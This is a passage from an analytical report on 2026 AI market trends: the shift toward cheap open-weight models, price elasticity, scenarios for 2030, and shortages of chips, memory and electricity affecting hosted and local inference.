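A group of models can also lose share while its use grows. OpenRouter processed 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026, according to its *State of AI 2026* (2026). Models whose combined share fell from 80% to 20% between those weeks would still have processed more than eleven times as many tokens in the second. Much of the growth came from agents, which sent 19% of the tokens in December 2025 and 79% in November 2026. Cheap models may have taken on much of this new work without replacing other models on many existing tasks.

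OpenRouter is also a poor sample of the market. Its customers are mostly developers who want to switch easily between models, and they are probably more sensitive to price than most customers. The data leave out people who use ChatGPT or Claude through a subscription and companies that buy directly from a model's maker or through a cloud company. Matsuoka adds that some of the growth is existing work that customers moved to OpenRouter, and that subsidized prices inflate the volume of Chinese models.

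Evidence from large companies shows a much smaller shift. In UBS's August research, which mostly covered large companies outside the technology industry, GPT and Claude were still the usual choices and few companies put Chinese open-weight models first. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) quotes the chief AI engineer at the consulting firm PwC, who said of open-weight models that month, "I don't see it at scale at this point". Ramp's lead economist described the growth of business spending on open-weight models as "marginal but meaningful". This is compatible with OpenRouter's figures because open-weight tokens are so cheap that they can make up more than a quarter of tokens but a tiny part of spending, as they did on Vercel in June.

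### Why people pay for closed models

Frank Nagle of MIT and Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech studied OpenRouter before most of this shift, when closed models still processed nearly 80% of its tokens. According to MIT Sloan, open models performed about 90% as well as closed ones on release, quickly narrowed the gap, and cost 87% less to run. These figures suggest that many users were overpaying.

Some buyers of closed models were probably paying more than they needed to. Switching takes work, since a company has to test the new model and rewrite its prompts, and many buyers may not have known how good the alternatives were. But a model that scores 10% lower can do much worse on long tasks, as the earlier 500-step example showed. Large companies also care about security and legal compliance, and UBS found this especially true of government and defense suppliers. Such buyers can reasonably pay more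 for a closed model even if the benchmark scores are almost equal.

The events of 2026 suggest that habit and lack of information explained part of the old pattern, at least among OpenRouter's customers. Open models' share of tokens grew from about a fifth to more than half after bills rose and better open models appeared. Because both changes happened at about the same time, their effects can't be separated in the data.

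Evans expects frontier models to become a low-margin commodity as the supply crunch eases, unless, for example, one developer pulls far ahead. In the newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert instead expects the leading labs to form an oligopoly like today's cloud market, while open models create more value overall but spread it across many more companies. OpenRouter's customers behave somewhat as Lambert predicts, since they buy most of their tokens at low prices but spend much of their money on closed models.

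### Cheaper hosted models or local ones?

Nearly all the measured movement was from expensive hosted models to cheaper hosted ones. OpenRouter and Vercel normally send requests to data centers. 龙 reports that Together, Fireworks and Baseten, which rent out access to these cheaper models, had combined annual revenue of more than $4 billion by the middle of the year. Amazon's cloud offers DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, GLM and MiniMax models alongside Claude.

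Many of the popular cheap models are not small. Harvey's everyday model, GLM-5.2, is far too large for a laptop. According to ifeng, half the customers of the data-analysis company Hex connected a Kimi model within two weeks in July. Kimi K3 is even larger than GLM-5.2. The price shock therefore changed who controlled the weights more than where models ran. Its effect on model size is harder to judge, because price only roughly tracks parameter count.

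Local use may have grown at the same time, but there seems to be no public measure of it because laptops and company servers don't report their token counts to anyone. Download counts are a weak substitute, since a model downloaded once may never be run or may be used all day. The lack of usage reports is also why a move to local models would matter for oversight.

The remaining evidence comes from individual cases. A large global bank began running Qwen on its own machines to limit its spending on Claude and similar models, according to 赵. This replaced per-token charges with a fixed amount of hardware and avoided the legal risk of sending data to an outside host of a Chinese model. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted by Kulp, sees interest in local hosting mainly in regulated industries such as finance and healthcare, where companies want to keep data on their own premises.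 Matsuoka expects the same motive to lead many companies in Japan, Europe and elsewhere in Asia to go directly to open-weight models on their own machines, without first renting from American providers.

In most of these cases, data privacy matters at least as much as price. That fits the earlier cost comparison, in which hosted models were cheaper for most users. Switching to a cheaper hosted model may also take only a few changes to a program.

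### Whether lower prices raise total use

If AI gets cheaper, people may use so much more of it that total spending rises. A related effect, the Jevons paradox, occurs when more efficient use of a resource increases its total consumption. Mills reports that Citadel Securities found lower token prices were increasing both use and total spending, and that Morgan Stanley expects cheap Chinese models to increase demand for computing. Developers of more expensive models could then lose market share to cheap ones and still grow.

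Price elasticity measures how strongly use responds to price. At an elasticity of 1, a small price cut leaves total spending unchanged. Above 1, spending rises, and below 1 it falls. On OpenRouter, weekly paid token use rose 44-fold between early January and mid-November, while the average price fell 83% and spending rose 7.6-fold, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). By its estimate, elasticity was 5.5 between April and June but only 1.2 between October and mid-November. In the latest four-week comparison, token use rose 39% but spending hardly changed, which is consistent with an elasticity of about 1.

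These numbers make the effect of price look larger than it was. Agents became more capable during the year and new customers joined, so use would have grown even at constant prices. Part of the fall in the average price also came from customers choosing cheaper models. The data strongly support the claim that use grew faster than prices fell in 2026, but the autumn slowdown is a reason to doubt that further price cuts will keep raising revenue.

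### Five scenarios for 2030

On July 8, 2026, before the September price cuts, Matsuoka published five scenarios for the AI industry through 2030.

| Scenario | Probability | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating landlord oligopoly | 25% | Owners of older, paid-off chips set prices for ordinary use, and closed developers rent from them |
| Commoditization crash | 25% | Token use grows less than 1.7-fold a year, or frontier prices fall along with cheap ones, and companies that bought chips at peak prices take losses |
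| Jevons absorption | 20% | Token use grows at least 2.5-fold a year and fills the new data centers |
| System-layer re-differentiation | 18% | Routers handle most work with cheap models and pass the hard tasks to closed ones, whose prices hold |
| Geopolitical bifurcation | 12% | Export controls extend to models, and much of the world outside the West standardizes on Chinese open-weight models |

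The probabilities are one researcher's judgment, and they changed substantially during drafting. The crash scenario's probability started at 15%, peaked at 30%, and settled at 25%. The scenarios also overlap. Matsuoka treats the brief government-ordered suspension of a frontier model in June as a precedent for the last scenario, but says such restrictions could occur in several of the others.

Matsuoka says one warning sign of a crash is that token use grows while spending stalls. This later happened on OpenRouter in the four weeks to mid-November, but Matsuoka's test requires two consecutive quarters, and OpenRouter is only one platform. Another sign is a price cut of more than 30% on leading closed models. The September cuts nearly met this test, but Anthropic's applied to Opus and not to the more expensive Fable.

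Local models play only a supporting role in this forecast. In the crash scenario, they help take business away from data centers. In the bifurcation scenario, governments and companies outside the United States value running open-weight models on their own machines. In the other three scenarios, most AI use stays in data centers, even where open-weight models handle much of it.

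## Shortages of chips and memory

During a shortage, a provider may not have enough chips to serve everyone willing to pay. It can then limit each customer's use, raise prices or let answers slow down. In the spring of 2026, AI companies mostly chose limits. In late March, heavy users of Claude began reaching their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Anthropic made sessions use up the limits faster at peak hours and stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began closing its video service, Sora, as the number of developers using its coding assistant grew to four million a week.

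Lennart Heim, a computing policy researcher whom the magazine interviewed, blames flat-rate pricing. A customer who uses AI ten times as much costs the provider about ten times as much but pays the same subscription. Heim thinks companies prefer limits to higher prices because limits let everyone keep some access. Companies can also move people to a smaller model by changing the default. ChatGPT's automatic mode routes each question to a model, and Anthropic began defaulting to its smaller model, Sonnet. A shortage can shift use toward smaller models even if no one switches providers.

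### Token demand and supply

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimated how many tokens the newest chips could produce. It is an informal analysis by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that such pieces give their authors' views, not the organization's.

Emberson and Sevilla imagined that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 3.4 million, were running the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6. The chips sit in racks of 72. If B users each send an 8,000-token prompt and get a 1,000-token answer, a rack of GB200s needs this much time:

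Arithmetic: 1.5 × B milliseconds

Memory reads: 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

Memory reads and computation can overlap, so a batch takes as long as the slower of the two. Reading the model's 500 gigabytes a thousand times, once per output token, takes 869 milliseconds regardless of the number of users. With 100 users, memory reads take 919 milliseconds in total, and the rack produces about 109,000 tokens a second. With 869 users, memory reads and computation each take 1.3 seconds, and the rack produces about 667,000 tokens a second. Adding more users beyond that doesn't increase output.

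Emberson and Sevilla then allowed for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. They also adjusted for the chips' actual performance in 111 tests, which lowered the estimate to about 400,000 tokens a second per rack. Longer prompts greatly reduce capacity.

| Length of prompt | Output tokens per second, all 3.4 million chips |
|---|---|
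| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

One estimate of demand is based on the roughly 14 million programmers who use AI every day. If all of them used it as heavily as employees at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The chips could easily meet that demand with short prompts, but perhaps not with the very long ones that coding agents often send.

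Supply was growing about 3.4-fold a year and demand about 10-fold. If supply started at the 6 billion tokens a second in the table and these rates held, demand would overtake it in under five months starting from 4 billion tokens a second, or in about three years starting from 200 million.

The weakest part of the estimate is the growth rate of demand, which comes largely from Google's token counts. Those counts include the AI summaries that Google adds to search results whether or not anyone asks for them. Matsuoka argues that such tokens are poor evidence of what people would pay for, and estimates that underlying demand is growing two- to threefold a year. At that rate, supply would be growing faster than demand, and the shortage would ease by itself.

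The supply figure has two errors that may roughly cancel out. It leaves out older and rival chips, which make up about 60% of the world's AI computing power. It also counts every chip as serving customers, although Heim cites reports that about 60% of AI companies' computing goes to research and development.

### Chip rents in late 2026

Rents for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 chips fell 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most contracts, according to SemiAnalysis data in 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). For most of the year, large AI and cloud companies had taken nearly all new chips on five-year contracts, leaving few for customers who wanted shorter leases. Much more supply is due in 2027. An Nvidia program with smaller cloud companies is adding over 600 megawatts, and SpaceX is building up to 3 gigawatts. New US export rules also freed about 300 megawatts that overseas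 customers had been renting.

SpaceX cut its rental price for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to $10–12, according to Parekh (2026) in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips. Some AI developers were renting out servers they no longer needed, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*.

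These price cuts didn't reach every kind of cluster. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reported Elon Musk's claim that clusters of about 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper while tightly connected ones cost more. Musk has a reason to play down the fall, since SpaceX rents out chips. But SpaceX was also looking to rent GB300s for its own Grok model, to free Colossus 2, its data center, entirely for training. If Musk is right, supply eased first for the hardware that small and mid-sized hosted models need, while the large, tightly connected clusters needed to train frontier models were still scarce.

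Rents for Nvidia's B200 chip rose 48% from late August, by Parekh's figures, but Anthropic's token prices fell by almost half over the same period. Epoch AI had expected scarce chips to make tokens from large models more expensive. More efficient models and competition apparently outweighed the higher chip rents.

### Why the memory shortage affects laptops and data centers

Almost every computer uses DRAM as its working memory. AI chips use stacks of it called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and servers, laptops, phones and graphics cards use other types. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron dominate production and can shift much of their factory capacity from one type to another. In 2026 they shifted capacity toward HBM and server memory.

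This left less memory for machines that could run local models. Memory makers kept delivering the amounts they had promised PC makers for 2026, but the supply for PCs may shrink in 2027 as more capacity goes to servers, according to *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026). Graphics cards are affected too, because suppliers are phasing out an older type of graphics memory and the newer type competes with server memory for advanced production lines. Phone makers are settling on 12 gigabytes of memory for expensive models and 8 for mid-range ones, according to *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Keep Rising and Squeeze Smartphone Builds* (2026). The 4-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B takes up 17 gigabytes, so it won't fit in the memory of either.

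High memory prices affect data centers too. The market research firm TrendForce estimated in *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) that DRAM and flash storage would take up 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. It expected their total capital spending to rise by 50% between those years. These figures imply that capital spending on everything except memory would fall by about 9%.

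However, data centers use memory far more efficiently. Suppose 16 people use the 20-gigabyte model from the earlier cost comparison, each with 1 gigabyte of stored conversation. They need 36 gigabytes in total on a shared chip, which holds one copy of the model, but 336 on 16 laptops, where most of the memory sits unused for most of the day. This is a strong reason to put scarce memory in data centers, and providers can outbid laptop buyers because they earn more from each gigabyte.

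### Memory prices in 2026

Sources disagree about whether memory got cheaper in the middle of the year. In *Local Models Within Reach*, Suiche, who builds software for AI agents, wrote in spring 2026 that OpenAI had canceled large memory orders and that DRAM prices were "normalizing". Lower prices would have made laptops with 64 or 128 gigabytes of memory more common purchases.

The market data contradict this. TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26* reported that revenue rose 59.5% even though shipments grew only modestly. If shipments grew by 5%, the average price rose by about 52% in three months. In July, TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) said contract prices were already at record highs and forecast another rise of 13% to 18%. Memory makers had told customers to expect increases of 20% to 30%, according to TrendForce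 News' *Memory Rally Extends as ADATA Reportedly Sees Q3 DRAM Prices Up 20-30%* (2026).

Memory is sold in two markets, which may partly explain the confusion. Large manufacturers negotiate contract prices every few months, while smaller buyers pay spot prices that change daily. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) found contract prices still rising in July, while spot trading was thin and buyers resisted higher prices. Someone who followed only the spot market could think the shortage was ending.

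The size of the rise is less certain than its direction. The higher estimates below for the second, third and fourth quarters come from 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), which relays press reports that TrendForce cited. The lower estimates for the third and fourth quarters are the low ends of TrendForce's own ranges.

| Quarter of 2026 | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First | +90% | +90% |
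| Second | +52% | +80% |
| Third | +13% | +40% |
| Fourth (forecast) | +10% | +20% |
| Price at year's end, compared with the end of 2025 | 3.6 times | 5.7 times |

The first-quarter figure is Matsuoka's. The second quarter's 52% covers all DRAM, including HBM, so ordinary memory may have risen faster.

The memory shortage affects machines for local models most because they need so much memory. Suppose, as a round number, that a laptop maker paid $5 per gigabyte at the end of 2025. By the end of 2026, the memory for an ordinary 16-gigabyte laptop would cost about $210 to $380 more, and the memory for a 128-gigabyte one about $1,700 to $3,000 more. Long-term contracts may have spared some manufacturers part of this increase.

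Retail prices have risen more slowly so far. Apple raised the starting price of its 16-inch laptop with the fastest chip by $400 in March, though memory may not be the only reason. In July, TrendForce expected all notebook prices to rise as manufacturers used up parts they had bought more cheaply. By October, memory costs were already hurting notebook sales, and PC makers had cut storage in mainstream models to save money, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026).

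If the $3,499 laptop in the earlier comparison cost $2,000 more, its hardware cost per million tokens would rise from $1.02 to about $1.60 with constant use. The cost per token wouldn't change for someone who already owns the laptop. A memory shortage therefore mostly stops new people from running models locally.

The memory shortage may ease slowly. TrendForce expects DRAM price increases to get smaller during 2027, but its quarterly forecasts, reported in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), still add up to a rise of 8% to 31% over the year. Another research firm, Counterpoint, expects prices to stabilize around mid-2027. Industry sources cited in Han's *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (2026) said that supply from the leading manufacturers would shrink by 30% to 50% for two to three quarters.

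### Why owners of older chips gain

Someone who bought chips before the shortage has already paid for the memory in them. In the earlier cost comparison, a new buyer in 2026 paid $0.174 per petabyte, 3.2 times as much as the $0.054 paid by the owner of a paid-off H100. Matsuoka expects that ratio to fall to 1.9 in 2027 with Nvidia's next generation of chips and then rise again. By 2029, owners of today's B200 chips will have paid them off and can run them for $0.022 per petabyte. If the memory shortage lasts until 2030, a new buyer will still pay more than four times as much as those owners. Expensive new hardware also gives owners a reason to keep their old chips in service longer.

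Matsuoka concludes that established owners can price newcomers out of the market. In 2026 they did not need to, because rents were far above both groups' costs. H100s rented for an average of $2.74 an hour in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The following figures are rents divided by the amount of memory each chip reads in an hour, on Matsuoka's assumptions.

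| Chip | Owner's cost per petabyte | Rent per petabyte |
|---|---|---|
| H100, paid off | $0.054 | $0.45 |
| Blackwell, bought new in 2026 | $0.174 | $0.63 to $0.76 |

The Blackwell rents are SpaceX's asking prices after its cut, so the comparison is rough. It still suggests that anyone with chips to rent out made money during the shortage and that older chips had the largest margin. The cost gap will matter more if rents collapse, because the owner of an H100 could lower its rent by almost 90% before losing money on each hour.

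Renters also paid about 30% to 40% less per petabyte on the older chip, as long as their model fit on it. GLM-5.2 at 8 bits needs ten H100s but only three GB300s, and splitting a model across ten chips slows it down because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Matsuoka estimates that older fleets are the cheapest option for models of up to about 100 to 200 gigabytes. Many good open-weight models fit within that limit once quantized, including GPT-OSS-120B, which needs about 60 gigabytes at 4 bits and fits on one H100.

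A gradual shortage can therefore favor mid-sized models in data centers over both the largest models and local ones. The largest models need new chips and local models need new laptops, both with expensive memory, while a mid-sized hosted model can run on chips bought years ago. These older chips don't require open weights, so Anthropic or OpenAI could run their own smaller models on them. Open-weight models benefit mainly because any owner of old chips can offer them.

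### If chip production stopped

Chip production kept growing during the 2026 shortage. JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027, according to Parekh. A war, blockade or earthquake in Taiwan could instead cut production, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. If its factories stopped, the world would have to rely on the chips already installed and could not replace those that failed. After one year without new chips, capacity would be less than a third of what it would have been at Epoch AI's growth rate.

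Large cloud and AI companies hold most of the installed chips and would decide who could use them in a shortage. A few contracts already cover very large numbers of chips. SpaceX, for example, leases all of its Colossus 1 data center, with more than 200,000 chips, to Anthropic for about $1.25 billion a month. Providers would probably ration access much more strictly than they did in spring 2026 and reserve the largest models for the customers who pay most.

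Laptops would keep working, but they couldn't replace the data centers. The GB200 and GB300 racks that Epoch AI counted can together read about 28 million terabytes a second from memory. Matching that would take about 51 million laptops with Apple's M4 Max chip, probably far more than exist, and a laptop can't use each read to serve hundreds of users at once.

Consumer machines could still answer many ordinary questions in an emergency. Suppose ten million people had such laptops, each running a model with 3 billion active parameters at about 150 tokens a second. If each laptop generated text 5% of the time, together they would produce about 75 million tokens a second. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Google produced about 130 million output tokens a second across all its services. But the laptops would be limited to a small model, and they would be slow at reading the long prompts that agents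 need.

The number of capable laptops would also stop growing, since TSMC makes Apple's processors and the chips in Nvidia's graphics cards. Memory might become cheaper, because much of the world's DRAM comes from South Korea and there would be fewer new processors to use it with, but that wouldn't help much if people couldn't buy a processor.

Frontier developers could still train models on their existing clusters, but they would have to divide that computing between research and customers. If 60% of their computing goes to research and development, moving all of it to customers would increase serving capacity 2.5-fold. That would cover about five months of growth in demand at Epoch AI's rate, or a year at the middle of Matsuoka's range. After that, developers would have to turn customers away, even with no new models in development.

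If frontier developers did freeze training, smaller developers could catch up. At the growth rates in the earlier calculation, a developer spending $40 million per model would match frozen frontier models costing $1.5 billion each in about three and a half years through better algorithms alone. It would probably take longer, because chips would become much more expensive and finding better algorithms also takes computing power.

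### China's smaller supply

Hosted AI use in China evidently grew quickly even though US export controls have limited the country's supply of advanced chips for years. Matsuoka cites third-party trackers that put Chinese AI use at about 180 trillion tokens a day in February 2026, six times the level of mid-2025. Most of this use was presumably hosted, because trackers can hardly count tokens generated on people's own computers.

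One reason is that Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers. The US export rules that freed 300 megawatts for other customers in late 2026 were meant to end these rentals, so the earlier growth may be a poor guide to growth in 2027.

Chinese developers also save chip time with mixture-of-experts models. Kimi K2.6, for example, has only 32 billion active parameters, though its 500 gigabytes of weights make it too large to run on a laptop. Developers elsewhere use the same design, so export controls can't be the only reason for it.

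Matsuoka argues that China can escape the global memory shortage because it now makes its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Matsuoka's evidence is LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen with 40,960 Chinese-designed processors, each with about 32 gigabytes of domestic HBM. Together they have about 1,300 terabytes, less than 0.2% of the HBM in the Nvidia racks that Epoch AI counted. LineShine is therefore weak evidence that China can make enough HBM, although it shows that China can make some. Matsuoka also cautions that the machine doesn't yet show any cost advantage in running AI models.

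Export controls may also encourage Chinese developers to publish their models' weights. Providers in other countries can then run the models on chips that the developers can't buy, as several companies already do with GLM-5.2. Tighter controls could therefore increase the use of Chinese open-weight models in American data centers.

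## Shortages of electricity

An electricity shortage can raise the price of power or limit how much a site can get. New chips cost so much more than the power they use that even doubling the electricity price hardly changes the total cost of buying and running one. But a data center without a grid connection may be unable to run its chips at any price.

### Electricity's share of the cost

With Matsuoka's parameters, a new GB300 costs about $2.75 an hour to own and run. Electricity accounts for 15 cents of that, or 5%. The owner of a paid-off H100 spends only about 32 cents an hour, and 7 cents of that, or 23%, goes to electricity.

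The laptop in the earlier cost comparison used about one kilowatt-hour per million tokens, at an assumed price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. In August 2026, US households paid an average of 18.16 cents and industrial customers 9.64 cents, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026). The table uses the household average for the laptop and Matsuoka's 8 cents for the data-center chips, and shows what happens if each price doubles.

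| Machine running the 20-billion-parameter model | Cost per million tokens | Cost at double the electricity price | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| New GB300, 16 users at once | $0.217 | $0.229 | 5% |
| Paid-off H100, 16 users at once | $0.067 | $0.082 | 23% |
| Laptop bought for the purpose, always in use | $1.20 | $1.39 | 15% |
| Laptop the user owns anyway | $0.18 | $0.37 | 100% |

Doubling the price of electricity adds between 1 and 2 cents per million tokens in the data center and 18 cents on the laptop. Expensive electricity is therefore a reason to use shared chips, unless only the data center's price rises. Higher prices also slightly reduce the advantage of owning old chips, from 3.2 times cheaper than new ones to 2.8 times.

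Actual price rises in the United States were much smaller. The average price rose 5.1% in the year to August 2026, and the industrial price rose 7.3%, which would raise the hourly cost of a paid-off H100 by less than 2%. Some states had a real shock, with prices rising 25.6% in Hawaii and 17.3% in Georgia, though they fell 18.2% in Connecticut. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, an overview from the International Energy Agency, also describes an energy crisis linked to the conflict in the Middle East. The agency considers the broader effects still unknown, but expects they could influence which fuels data centers use and where companies build them.

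Even a severe rise in electricity prices would not make owners switch off their chips. At October's average rent of $2.74 an hour, an H100 would earn more than its electricity cost unless the price of electricity rose above about $2.70 per kilowatt-hour, over thirty times Matsuoka's price.

### Energy per answer

Saad-Falcon and colleagues, who ran the million-query test of local models, also measured the models' accuracy per watt of power and per joule of energy. A joule is a unit of energy, and a watt is one joule per second. A machine that draws too many watts can overload a circuit, while the electricity bill depends on the total joules it uses.

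A machine that draws less power can use more energy per task. On command-line tasks with the open-weight model MiniMax-M2.5, an Apple M4 Max computer drew 295 watts for about 22 seconds per task, while a server with eight H100s drew 1,151 watts for 2 seconds. The Apple computer drew about a quarter of the power but used nearly three times as much energy.

With the same model on both machines, Nvidia's B200 data-center chip had 1.4 times the M4 Max's accuracy per watt and 1.6 to 2.3 times its accuracy per joule. SambaNova's SN40L, also a data-center chip, had 6.5 to 7.4 times the M4 Max's accuracy per joule. Every machine in these tests handled one request at a time, which understates how efficient a busy data center can be. When the B200 handled 64 requests at once, its accuracy per joule was 11 to 20 times as high as with one, because its power draw rose only from 255 to 883 watts.

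These are the figures for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B.

| Machine | Requests at once | Energy per query |
|---|---|---|
| Apple M4 Max | 1 | about 15,100 joules |
| Nvidia B200 | 1 | about 6,400 joules |
| Nvidia B200 | 64 | about 550 joules |

The measurements for the Apple computer are shaky. Dividing its accuracy by its accuracy per watt gives a power draw of about 350 watts with the Qwen3 models but only about 170 with GPT-OSS-120B, a large difference for one machine. At 170 watts, it would have beaten the B200 per watt on the Qwen3 models and nearly matched it per joule. But the advantage of batching is much too large for this uncertainty to reverse. The measurements also cover only the chips, not the data center's cooling.

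### Why routing to local machines can still save energy

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also simulated a day's traffic of 80.2 million queries. In the baseline, every query went to a large model, Qwen3-235B, on H200 chips that each served 16 requests at once. In the alternative, a router sent easy queries to four models of 4 to 20 billion parameters on M4 Max computers that each handled one query at a time. Energy use fell by 80.4% with a perfect router, by 64.3% with a router that was right 80% of the time, and by 48.4% with one that was right 60% of the time.

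Moving queries from a large model to small ones saves energy even on less efficient machines, because the small models need so much less energy that they more than make up for the hardware. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a query takes 100 units of energy on a large hosted model, 3 on a small hosted one and 30 on the same small model on a desktop.

| Where 100 queries go | Total energy | Saving |
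|---|---|---|
| All to the large hosted model | 10,000 | 0% |
| 80 to the small model on desktops, 20 to the large one | 4,400 | 56% |
| 80 to the small model in a data center, 20 to the large one | 2,240 | 78% |

All of the saving comes from the smaller model. Running it on desktops gives part of the saving back.

The simulated savings are probably too large. With perfect routing, 80.7% of the queries went to small models and energy use fell by 80.4%. If all queries would have taken about the same energy on the large model, the small models used only about 0.4% as much energy per query as the large model. This is hard to believe, since the large model uses 22 billion parameters per token and one of the small ones uses 14 billion. The real saving from sending queries to desktops is probably well below 64%.

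Easy questions also account for little of data centers' electricity use. The IEA estimates that if simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1% of data centers' consumption. Reasoning, video generation and agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request. Laptops could therefore answer a large share of people's questions without freeing much power for other uses.

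### Limits on a site's power

The insurance broker Howden estimates that data centers' power demand is growing 19% a year and the grid 2%, according to *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026). Utilities can take years to build transmission lines and connect new sites, as Osmonbekov (2026) explains in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*. Slides from the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) also list transformers and gas turbines among the bottlenecks.

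Local opposition adds to the delays. After the US midterm elections in November, the analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 gigawatts of planned data-center capacity faced new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). Many of these projects would probably never have gone ahead anyway, since all the world's data centers used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of about 55 gigawatts. Many proposals in Britain will probably not be built either, because the roughly 140 proposed data centers there could need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's current peak demand (IET, *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*).

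So far, these limits have slowed growth without stopping it. Data centers' electricity use rose 17% in 2025, and use by AI-focused data centers rose 50%. The IEA expects data centers' total use to roughly double to 950 terawatt-hours by 2030. Although investment has boomed over the past year, this forecast is close to the IEA's previous one because the bottlenecks have made faster growth less likely.

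Many US developers are trying to avoid the wait by generating their own power from natural gas. About a fifth of these projects have started clearing land or building. But a reliable on-site supply requires 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data center needs, and gas turbines are scarce. The IEA expects on-site gas to power 15 to 27 gigawatts of data centers by 2030.

*The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports that developers are also becoming more flexible about when they use power. For example, a data center with a non-firm connection gets power sooner but lets the grid operator reduce its supply at busy times, which is called curtailment. During those hours, a provider could pause training, use batteries or send more requests to smaller models. Users might then get a smaller model for an afternoon without switching providers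 or even noticing.

### What providers do with limited power

A provider that can't get more power will try to earn as much as possible from each kilowatt, which favors new chips, whereas a memory shortage favors old ones. At October's rents, an H100 earned about $3.50 an hour per kilowatt of chip power after running costs. A new GB300 rented at $10 an hour, the low end of SpaceX's asking prices, would earn about $5.20 per kilowatt, even after the cost of buying it. Matsuoka expects owners at power-limited sites to replace old chips when new ones earn more per watt. He calculates that Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, will read 2.2 times as much data per watt as the H100.

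The same calculation applies to models, and it can favor frontier models over small ones. If a frontier model uses ten times as much energy per token as a small model but its tokens sell for twenty times as much, the provider earns more by using its power to run the frontier model. Customers who pay less would then face tighter usage limits or have to go elsewhere. Power shortages are more likely to favor small models where customers won't pay much extra for a better answer.

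### Moving demand to homes

People can run models on a laptop without waiting for a new grid connection because their homes already have one. At 100 watts, a laptop draws far less than an oven. If ten million laptops each generated text 5% of the time, they would draw about 50 megawatts on average, spread over ten million homes. A data center drawing that much power would need its own connection.

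But homes and data centers draw on the same power plants, and laptops need more electricity for the same work. With the 20-billion-parameter model, a laptop uses about 1 kilowatt-hour per million tokens, while an H100 serving 16 users uses about 0.19, including cooling. Moving work to laptops therefore helps if grid connections are scarce but worsens the shortage if power plants can't produce enough.

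The grids that supply homes sometimes lack spare capacity too. US homes used 7.9% more electricity in August 2026 than a year earlier, and the weather was hotter in 45 states. Running local models on hot evenings would add to demand when it was already highest. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also warn that agents running constantly on home computers could increase total energy use, even if each answer took less energy than before.

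### Will energy force a move to small models?

*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal et al., 2026) argues that ever-larger general models will run into physical limits. It says that running models already takes 80% to 90% of AI computing, that reasoning models need more computing for each query, and that giant data centers concentrate electricity demand in a few places. The Princeton team proposes "societies" of small models that each specialize in one field, with another small model assigning the work. Many of these models would run on phones and laptops, which would spread the electricity demand over existing grids. The team calls this the only environmentally viable way to provide AI for billions of daily uses.

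Belova and colleagues' main energy comparison gives little support to that conclusion. A laptop chip answered a 64-token prompt in 0.4 seconds at 7 watts, using about 3 joules. A query to the large model DeepSeek R1, with 10,000 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens, used about 29 watt-hours, or over 100,000 joules. They acknowledge that the two tasks are too different to compare. The same R1 query used only about 7 watt-hours on Microsoft's cloud, so hosting also made a large difference.

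Their estimate that a model with 7 to 14 billion parameters needs 0.005 to 0.01 joules per token on a phone also seems to be wrong. Saad-Falcon and colleagues list the iPhone 16 Pro's memory bandwidth as 60 gigabytes per second and measured about 9.5 watts on that phone with a smaller 4-bit model. That bandwidth allows at most 17 tokens a second with a 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. At the same power, the larger model would need about 0.55 joules per token, more than 50 times the upper estimate. On an H100 with 16 users, it would need about 0.12 joules per token.

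Phones still use less energy per query than desktops. With a 4-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, the iPhone used about 350 joules per query and the M4 Max about 840. But the iPhone was slower (37 seconds versus 3.5) and less accurate (38% versus 44.5%).

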